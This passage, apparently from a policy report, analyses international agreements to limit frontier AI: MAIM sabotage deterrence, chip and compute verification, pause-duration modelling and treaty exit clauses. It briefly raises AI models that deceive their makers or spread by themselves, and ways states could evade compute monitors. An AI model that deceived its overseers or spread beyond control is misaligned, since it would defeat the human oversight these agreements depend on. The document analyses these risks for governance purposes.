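The proposed limit is strict. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about twenty times the limit. An H100 does roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so a hidden cluster of 16 would have to run continuously for about two years to reach it. Like the INF Treaty, the draft bans a whole class of things. But both sides could spare the missiles that treaty banned, and neither side in the AI rivalry is ready to give up its best models. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet, and that better training methods could weaken a limit based on calculations. A lower limit leaves less tinder than Plan A does, but companies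 would have to give up far more from the first day.

### A joint agency or a shared project

A joint body for AI could inspect other people's work or build AI itself. In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. They also suggested that governments might set up one project that many existing efforts would join. Later that year, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a consortium called MAGIC. States would first sign a moratorium on advanced AI development outside the consortium, then pay for a single secure laboratory, and finally share what it produced. Others propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, although CERN publishes its results and does no secret work.

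Unlike inspections, a shared laboratory would let each side's scientists see the work as it happened, so neither government could use a breakthrough against the other before the other knew of it. ABACC is the encouraging precedent for a joint body, but Argentina and Brazil created it only after a decade of visits and common rules, when their nuclear programmes were about equally advanced. MAGIC, the proposed shared laboratory, would start at roughly the stage they reached last.

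The early nuclear rivalry is a closer match to the AI race. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Moscow wanted the bombs banned first and objected to losing its veto over penalties. It would not freeze its own program while it was behind, and it tested a bomb in 1949. Washington and Beijing would face the same dispute over who moves first in any deal to control AI, although China is much closer behind than the Soviet Union was in 1946.

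Each partner in a joint project also learns how to continue alone. A. Q. Khan, the engineer who later supplied Libya and North Korea, copied centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company shared by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Joint AI projects could start with safety research, such as ways to detect a model that deceives its makers, because each side gains if the other's AI stays under control. Some of that research would also improve products, so the partners would still need to be careful about what they share.

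Plan A raises a different concern about a single laboratory, which is that a small group would control the only superintelligent systems. It proposes that dozens of companies in several countries reach the frontier together. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose own plan comes next, also reject a "CERN for AI", because if it left China out, Beijing could reasonably see it as an alliance's attempt to win.

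### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They start from a prediction. A state that sees a rival close to AI dominance will not wait for it, and will try to wreck the project. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

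- The state spies on the rival's AI projects.
- Its agents or hackers secretly damage training data, models or chip plants, so that the finished system disappoints.
- It openly attacks the cooling or power supply of data centres with cyberweapons.
- It bombs the data centres.
- It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, which could lead to a wider war.

The paper predicts that the lower steps of the ladder will usually be enough, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. It also recommends that rivals make the threat less erratic by explaining the ladder to each other beforehand, building data centres away from cities, avoiding fortifications that look like preparation for a sprint, and letting inspectors in.

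Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence regime described in "Superintelligence Strategy", is by itself a standoff. The paper's proposed way out comes later, once trade and growth from ordinary AI have eased relations. The rivals could then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision, accepting little risk and agreeing in advance on how to share the benefits. The paper gives this last stage much less space than the threats that come before it.

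Researchers at RAND and MIRI questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), noted that a state loses about as much by stopping its own project as by having it sabotaged. David Abecassis of MIRI made much the same point. Suppose sabotage stops a project nine times in ten and success is worth 100. If failure costs nothing beyond the project itself, trying is worth 10 on average. Giving up becomes the better choice only if failure carries an extra cost of more than about 11, and MAIM's lower steps do not obviously impose one.

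Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a state that races regardless. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and it might avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignored every warning, others would at least know its intentions. This defends MAIM as a way to slow a racing state and learn its intentions, which is less than the paper promised.

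Abecassis also objected that AI might take over AI research within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years. But when answering two other critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, they argue that this shift could put one country far ahead of a rival now only months behind. Both answers can be true only if the shift is slow enough for spies to notice but too fast for the rival to catch up. Nobody knows whether it would meet both conditions.

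Another dispute is over when sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja name one red line, a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation without people. They think some vagueness helps, and give the example of cyberattacks on the American power grid, which rivals avoid without knowing exactly what would follow. But a blackout is rare and obvious, whereas Amodei describes the automation of AI research as a broad spectrum along which companies have been moving for years. Each government would have to decide every few months whether the other had gone too far.

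Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That precedent looks weaker now, after a second round of war and with the enriched uranium still unaccounted for. China could also retaliate far more forcefully than Iran could. Still, Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that the temptation to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone writes rules for it.

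### Which routes fit together?

Restraint and negotiation work well together because a pause can come before the talks. Lifland recommends that Washington stop research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard for a deal like Plan A or the MIRI draft. To meet the objection that a country that has already stopped has less to trade, Washington could pause for a fixed period and say what would extend it. The group's later *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that domestic rules may have to come before an international deal.

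Negotiated agreements can also rely on deterrence. Coe and Vaynman showed that inspections often fail because they reveal targets, and a register of every large chip cluster would do the same. Plan A uses this exposure as its guarantee, since each side is meant to know where to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly see inspections growing out of a sabotage standoff, as governments look for something more reliable than spies. A joint agency could run the inspections under either arrangement, but a joint laboratory fits badly with sabotage because its members would be threatening their own investment.

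Racing to win closes off more options than the other routes do. It rewards secrecy and fortified laboratories, which make inspections harder to accept and, by MAIM's logic, invite attack. Amodei proposes slower work at home, talks with Beijing and continued export controls, to keep both winning and a negotiated limit possible. The controls may give the United States time to slow down. But Beijing may see them as the start of a race to win, and their removal may be the first thing it asks for in return for a limit.

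Lifland would support racing only if talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence regardless. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. It would first have to be very sure that the talks had failed, because these measures would make talks much harder to restart.

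## Could an AI agreement be verified the way arms agreements were?

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles by exchanging lists of them, looking for any left off the lists, counting what was at the bases and watching what left a factory gate. An AI agreement would require doing the same four things for chips and the computations they run. Engineers can already do parts of each, but the United States and China do none of them together.

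| Job | Counterpart for AI | In use in 2026 | In trials, or possible with existing tools | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Inventory of AI chips | Exporters check whether an order fits the buyer's business | Chips that confirm their location | A register shared by both governments |
| Completeness | Production and sales records | Satellites, spies and informants | Tracing chips already sold | Following every chip from factory to scrapyard |
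| Counting | Data-centre audits | Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour | Audits of the computing that each cloud customer receives | Accounts that explain nearly all chip time |
| Watching the gate | Monitoring what chips run | Security features on some chips | Devices that record a cluster's data traffic or a chip's current | Tamper-proof monitors on millions of chips |

### The list and what it leaves out

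The closest thing to a chip inventory in law is an American bill, the Chip Security Act, which Congress was still considering in November 2026. To stop smuggling to China, it would require some way of locating advanced AI chips, such as inspections, company statements or a signal from the chip itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association called these requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Still, companies have a reason to call an unwelcome rule impossible in public, so the private remark is probably better evidence of what is technically feasible.

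A trusted server can estimate a chip's distance by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in a cable cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up to make the chip seem closer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists this method as new but possible with existing technology, and suggests that tools built for export controls could later monitor an international agreement. These tools might work technically, but Beijing may not want to base a shared system on a tool that Washington designed to keep chips out of China.

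Sales records alone won't give a complete list of AI chips, because smugglers already move them on a large scale, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. Suppose a register lists a million chips and the owner has secretly moved 50,000 of them. If inspectors ask to see 100 chips chosen at random from the register, the chance that all 100 are in place is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If the owner has moved only 1,000, the chance is about 90 per cent, and inspectors would have to ask for about 3,000 chips to reduce it to 5 per cent.

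Sampling cannot reveal a chip that never entered the register. To find such chips, inspectors would need the chip factories' production records. If a factory were secret, they would depend on satellites, spies and informants, much as the IAEA does when it looks for hidden nuclear sites.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues study AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. They divide verification into four claims that inspectors have to test:

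- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large job.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre or a scattered equivalent.

A government that wants to cheat will pick the claim that is easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch a false statement on the first three claims 90 per cent of the time but find a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, the cheat faces a 20 per cent risk. So it makes sense to have several independent ways of testing each claim. The study describes six of these, which it calls layers:

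| Layer | What it would catch | How it could fail | Ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False accounts of what a chip ran | Flaws in the chip, or a chipmaker who helps the cheat | No |
| Taps on the data passing between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encrypted traffic, or gaps in what the taps record | No |
| Sensors for power and similar signals | Large jobs that the declared work cannot explain | Violations smaller than the margin of error | No |
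| Whistleblower programmes | Secrets known to many employees | A small, loyal team | Mostly |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that contradict each other | Well-rehearsed lies | Mostly |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Good counter-intelligence | In use |

Inspectors would learn the most from checks built into the chips. A chip could sign a record of each job, much as a cash register prints numbered receipts, and inspectors could use the records to see which model a data centre had trained and on what data. Engineers have built a limited version of this. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used related security features to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

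But hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke a certified security module made by Intel. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Makers usually cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and American inspectors would have to trust chips designed by Huawei.

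Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because both sides can examine the design before anyone attaches them. A tap on a fast link between servers would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap would have to store only samples or process the data on the spot. When Baker, Kulp and colleagues wrote, nobody knew how to prove from such traffic that a cluster had run only its declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic itself, but does not cover the search for undeclared chips.

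Power sensors would work alongside spot checks, in which inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an experimental monitor that flagged all undisguised training in development tests. However, the monitor could miss training and give no warning if its reference measurements were contaminated.

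The verification layers that depend on people take advantage of how hard it is to keep large AI projects secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest that every relevant employee regularly spend the same amount of time in an office guarded by the inspectors, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. A state could respond by giving the forbidden work to a few closely watched people, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

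Baker, Kulp and colleagues judge that the layers based on people could start with little preparation, although it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state. They expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They give no timetable, but they set out an order of work in which engineers build and pilot the tools, expert attackers try to break them, and factories then mass-produce them. Keeping the margin of error small could require one device for every chip, or millions in all. Funding has been modest. Funders granted 4.1 million dollars in 2024 for one family of such devices, and in 2025 announced another 2 to 10 million for hardware mechanisms more broadly. The work seems more likely to take years than months, although AI that finds security flaws could speed up the testing.

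In a 2023 study of nuclear inspections, Baker was more hopeful, concluding that, with preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had already overcome. Governments would need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

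History supports the advice to start early, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones. International inspectors began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The advice about chips looks harder to follow than it did in 2023, because Baker's argument that year relied on mechanisms inside the chips, where the later study found the worst security problems.

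### Accounting for a month of computing

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator under inspection would try to show that it has too little unexplained chip time for a violation. If a country declares a million chips, they can supply 720 million chip-hours in a 30-day month of 720 hours. If inspectors can match 684 million of these to declared work, the 36 million left unexplained are only 5 per cent of the total, but they equal 50,000 chips running all month.

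If inspectors could not account for 5 per cent of the computing time on a million chips, the gap would equal 50,000 chips running full-time. At about 10^15 calculations a second each, those chips could do 1.3 × 10^26 calculations in a month. Real training reaches perhaps 40 per cent of full speed, which would still be enough for two or three models the size of GPT-4. The missing time could also have an innocent explanation, such as idle or broken chips. A 5 per cent gap might be tolerable under a ceiling far above today's models. But to rule out a secret run of 10^24 calculations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, inspectors would have to account for all but about 280,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.04 per cent of the total.

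Matching chip-hours to declared work is difficult in itself, because the same job can take very different amounts of time. One method in the study by Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimates the time a job should have taken:

chip-hours explained = N / (P × u)

The number of chip-hours a declared job accounts for depends on how close its chips get to full speed. Suppose a job needs 10^26 calculations and each chip could do 3.6 × 10^18 an hour at full speed. If the chips reach 40% of that speed, the job accounts for about 69 million chip-hours, but at 50% it accounts for only 56 million. Inspectors have to assume a high percentage, or an operator who works more efficiently than they expect could hide the chip-hours it saves. But if they assume 50%, an honest operator at 40% is left with nearly 14 million chip-hours it cannot explain. Inspectors could help it reach the higher efficiency, but that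 would amount to giving technology to a rival.

The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa. In the invented uranium example earlier, a hidden bomb's worth was 56 kilograms out of 100 tonnes, or 0.056 per cent, about the same share as would hide a run of 10^24 calculations. Chips are easier to count than uranium is to measure, but computing leaves only records that its owner can edit, whereas inspectors in South Africa could still measure the uranium waste years later. Nobody could reconstruct past computing with the same confidence, so chip accounting has to start when the agreement does.

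### What the accounts would miss

Chips are suited to accounting because they are specialised and take up a lot of space. Better algorithms take up almost no space, yet they let the same number of chips do more. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, 50,000 hidden chips could do in three years what 400,000 can do today. Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on computing can hold indefinitely, but that verification would give societies time to prepare for new AI abilities.

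Governments could also try to restrict the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could monitor chips, which researchers need to test ideas, and the few people who can advance the frontier. But it expects AI to automate research, which would reduce the number of people worth monitoring.

Copied models are nearly as hard to track. In principle, security features or network taps could keep a model encrypted so that only monitored chips could run it. That might keep future models from going untracked, but it wouldn't help with models that companies have already published.

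Small, scattered computing is another gap in verification. By one measure of speed, 100 high-end gaming cards match 33 H100s, so MIRI's registration threshold of 16 H100s equals about 48 cards that anyone can buy in a shop. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track and inspect chips, does not cover consumer chips. Governments could monitor rented computing through cloud companies, as they monitor money through banks, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a company using its own chips goes through no such intermediary.

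Even a complete record of a training run would not show whether the resulting model is dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with two types of Soviet missile that inspectors told apart by their radiation. Trained experts could take that measurement independently and agree on what it meant. No comparable test detects a harmful AI model before it does harm. An agreement could avoid some of this difficulty by limiting quantities, such as the size of a training run, but these are only a rough guide to danger.

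Commercial secrets may be the obstacle to verification that governments care about most. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and defectors revealed that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme in breach of it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected one proposed method of verifying the treaty because it might expose companies' proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much of this information to protect as drug companies, and their data centres may also do military and intelligence work.

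### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspectors could settle some doubtful cases, but they might also spy. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, stresses that neither came from a technical calculation.

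A calculation would not have settled how many inspections were enough, either. Suppose, using invented figures, that seismometers recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and five were secret tests. Three random inspections would have about a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. One negotiator could consider 28 per cent an adequate deterrent while another considered 55 per cent reckless. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

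Daley draws three warnings for AI, one of which is that evidence of compliance also reveals secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argued. An inspector who checks the size of a training run may also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing and which sites serve its military.

Better analysis makes verification harder. From a series of harmless-looking reports, a rival may be able to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, and it can store the reports until it has better tools to study them. A state that fears this will hand over less data. That leaves more doubt about its compliance, so the other side demands more access.

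Finally, opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt against it. During the test-ban debate, they pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method worked but was difficult to carry out, and people disagreed about how much it mattered. Critics of an AI agreement will be able to point to many such methods, since the technical layers of verification have known weaknesses.

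Daley suggests designing systems that let the inspected side check exactly what information has left the building, and having specialists from both sides test the tools together before their governments commit to positions. For two decades a Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested methods that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. An AI agreement cannot wait that long, so Daley wants short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. There is some basis for this in joint work by Chinese and Western researchers. Their study *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines the possibilities and limits of verification between the two countries.

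In Daley's own test case, each side would declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would accept a limit. This would suit two governments that expect to stay close in AI capability and mainly want to avoid surprises. A government that expected a lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival advance notice.

### Would mutual inspection teams help?

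Washington and Beijing could inspect each other, as rivals usually have, or use a third party. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note that a third party may be easier to trust with secrets but takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a great power. One compromise they mention is a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

Argentina and Brazil draw their nuclear inspectors mostly from their own nuclear industries, which would be a poor way to choose inspectors for an AI agreement. The equivalent would be to send OpenAI engineers into DeepSeek's data centres, where they would be good at spotting violations but also at recognising ideas useful to their own company. Independent experts would be expensive to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a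 year and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at 500,000 to 3 million.

Computers could do the most sensitive checking instead, so that neither side has to show its code to a person from the other. In one arrangement that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe, the inspecting side supplies and guards a small group of computers, while the host controls every cable and person leaving the room. The host loads its code and data, and the computers test them against the rules and report little more than the result. Both sides would have to trust the computers and the controls around them, which may be easier than trusting each other's engineers.

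That would leave human teams with jobs closer to those at Votkinsk, such as checking serial numbers, seals, power meters and cameras. Having each country inspect the other seems to suit this work, because each government would believe its own people. It would also give both sides practice before much depended on the results. Each team could begin by choosing a hundred registered chips in the other country's data centres and asking to see them.

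## How long could an AI agreement last, and how would it be lifted?

An agreement to pause AI can become less safe every month even if both sides keep it. A pause stops research on more capable models, but factories keep making chips, so a government that starts cheating in the second year has far more compute than one that starts in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how long a pause between two rivals could last as compute grows.

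### Why a pause gets harder to police

In Gan's model the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's methods. If the leader halts, the follower needs more than six months to draw level, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. When speeds are constant, the catch-up time w is:

w = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in ability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. If copying closes 13 per cent of the gap a month and at first brings 3.9 times as much progress as the follower's own research, w is ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months.

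Gan's full model assumes that compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause catches up in 12 months. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The leader's visible lead is the same in all three cases, but a two-year delay cuts the time to detect the breakout and respond by about half.

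Governments can make up for the lost time with more monitoring, but they have to pay for it. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a breakout in progress. An agreement can hold only if m meets two conditions:

m ≥ ln((B − R)/(C − R)) / w

m ≤ (C − R) / η

C is a country's payoff if both hold back, B is its payoff if it breaks out and nobody responds, R is its payoff in an open race, and η is each country's cost per unit of monitoring. Under the first condition, inspectors are quick enough that a country should expect to lose by cheating. Under the second, monitoring costs each country no more than it gains from the deal.

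Gan sets C at 2.5, B at 3.2, R at 1 and η at 27. The logarithm is then 0.383, and the most that either country will pay for is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. Both conditions can hold only while w is at least 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The date changes a lot with the assumptions:

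| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both sides also do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |
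| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

These results depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, which raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cooperation doesn't break down at month 31.8 because too little of the planned 36-month pause is left for a cheater to catch up before the pause ends.

### How far to trust the dates

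Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and to control of AI, which determine C, B and R. The cost of monitoring is also a guess, and it affects the date more than almost anything else.

The follower in the main example is also weak. Its own research runs at the pace expected from 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute, and it makes most of its progress by copying. By Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, China had about a fifth of the American capacity in large AI clusters. Gan's table includes a similar case, in which the follower's own research runs at 42 per cent of the leader's pace, equivalent to having about 18 per cent of its compute, and cooperation holds only until month 2.5. The match is rough, because outsiders don't know how much of either country's compute goes into research, but it suggests that 18.9 months overestimates how long cooperation would last in the real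 rivalry.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. For example, it treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But even if the leader waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the start, the leader is still first to reach the model's most advanced level, in month 39.6, because it does research so much faster. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain nothing from a breakout.

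How long an agreement could last also depends on growth in compute. If the agreement froze the number of chips as well, w would stop falling in the model, although better training methods could have the same effect as more chips. Scher and colleagues also considered having governments destroy AI chips and close the factories that make them, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. Their draft treaty instead keeps the chips and relies on inspectors.

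Even under an agreement that meets both of Gan's conditions, the minimum level of monitoring gives inspectors only a 32 per cent chance of catching a breakout in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Reducing its chance of success to one in ten at the start of the pause would require an m of ln(10)/12, or 0.19, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for.

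In the model, a country can respond to cheating only by restarting its own research. In Gan's main example, both countries think a race carries a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. Along the model's own path of AI development the risk is 80 per cent, and a leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, as its rival would know. The threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race easier to survive, and cooperation ends in month 10.4. A threat to resume the race is therefore a weaker deterrent when the race looks more dangerous.

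Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's data centres would make an agreement last longer. If a cheat that is caught ends up with 0 instead of 1, the logarithm falls to ln(3.2/2.5), or 0.247, the necessary catch-up time falls to about 4.4 months, and the agreement in the main example lasts until about month 30. The extra time depends on both sides believing that a government would bomb or sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's data centres.

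The model also omits false alarms, the loss of secrets through monitoring that Coe and Vaynman stress, and any renegotiation during the agreement. False alarms and lost secrets would probably shorten an agreement, while the chance to renegotiate and renew it might lengthen it.

None of these variants lasts as long as Plan A's five-year pause. Gan also ran a version with slower AI progress and a planned pause of 72 months, but cooperation held only until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with matched safety research. The two governments could slow AI progress by using Plan A's joint control of new chips. Scher and colleagues, though, think even five years might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence safe.

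### Could governments lose the ability to stop?

Gan's clock starts when an agreement does. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that delay before an agreement is also dangerous, because governments that one day decide to restrain AI may find that they no longer can. Barnett works at MIRI, helped write its draft treaty, and takes that treaty as the model of what governments would need to enforce. The paper describes 15 ways of losing the option, in four groups:

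| Group | Mechanisms | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Untracked chips spread, many countries learn to make them, or owners fool the monitors | Difficult, except that they could fix the monitors |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small clusters, find better algorithms or get round research bans | Difficult or almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its files get out, or a model spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
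| Politics | Economies depend on AI, companies lobby, states refuse inspectors or penalties, or the great powers fall out | Mostly possible, sometimes difficult |

Better algorithms are the clearest case. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep pace at the low estimate, governments would have to lower MIRI's registration threshold from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. At the high estimate, the threshold would have to fall below one chip within the first year.

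A dangerous model would be even harder to undo. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, and the files of the largest openly published models total about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a dangerous model would prove little, since someone could have kept a copy, so Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains one. The paper also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a more dangerous successor. Companies are already moving towards models that do AI research, so they may be close to building one that meets this definition, and there is no agreed test for it.

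Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return. This makes the argument hard to check, since it fits a window that closes next year, closes in 2040 or has already closed. Some of the political mechanisms could also make an agreement easier to reach. Barnett notes that job losses or criminal misuse might turn the public against AI, and a frightened government might accept inspectors it refuses today. The technical mechanisms are more worrying because knowledge and copied files are hard to take back.

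The proposed precautions are fairly cheap. Governments would record who owns large stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent compute rather than buy chips, and make companies report dangerous AI abilities. Even a government that doubts the whole argument would benefit, for example from less smuggling.

### How earlier treaties provided for their end

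If an AI agreement lasts, somebody has to decide when it is no longer needed. Negotiators of missile and bomb treaties rarely faced this question, because nobody expected to want the weapons back once the danger had passed. Most people who propose a pause on AI, however, want the technology eventually.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys nine treaties, including START I, the NPT and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None of them defines a success that would end its limits. They mostly provide for a party that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several arms treaties let a state withdraw, with notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period was three months in the Biological Weapons Convention, six in START I and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear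 weapons requires 12 months, and a state at war stays bound until the war is over.

An exit clause may make a state more willing to join. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) summarises the reasoning: the clause insures each member against changed circumstances, and a long notice period protects the others from a sudden defection. A state that withdraws is still responsible for violations it committed before its withdrawal took effect, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*.

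If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally lets a state leave only with everyone's consent. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it. Finke thinks a non-member's rise in AI might qualify. That seems doubtful, because papers on the subject, including Finke's, already discuss this possibility, so negotiators would probably foresee it.

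### Four tests for lifting the limits

Finke calls a condition whose fulfilment loosens an agreement's limits a relaxation condition, and assumes that the limit is a cap on compute like MIRI's, which governments could raise in steps. Finke grades the candidates by four tests, here in order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** the condition is met when the danger has really fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it on paper.
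- **Sovereignty:** members keep a plausible way out if they change their minds.
- **Verifiability:** everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
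| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

A fixed term is easy to check, but it expires on the same day whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Companies that expected the limits to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race. If the limits instead ended after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A lack of incidents with weak models is also little evidence of how strong ones would behave.

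Progress in safety is the only candidate with a high grade for accuracy, but it is the hardest to specify. Members could appoint a council of experts, but a government might disagree with the council about which dangers matter, and would resent being bound by its verdict. They could instead require proven methods, such as mathematical guarantees about a model's behaviour, a full account of its internal concepts, or resistance to determined attackers. In a trial of the last kind that Finke describes, testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too early.

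Scher and colleagues would ask for several conditions to be met together before the limits are lifted: a safety field with a record of solving problems over years, expert consensus, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, internationally monitored project. Requiring them together would guard better against a mistake, but each extra requirement gives a member that wants to keep the limits another reason to refuse to lift them.

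### Five years, with four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year cap. At the start, members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members had not agreed on its proposals when the term ended, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses this order for AI, with limits first and the conditions for lifting them worked out later.

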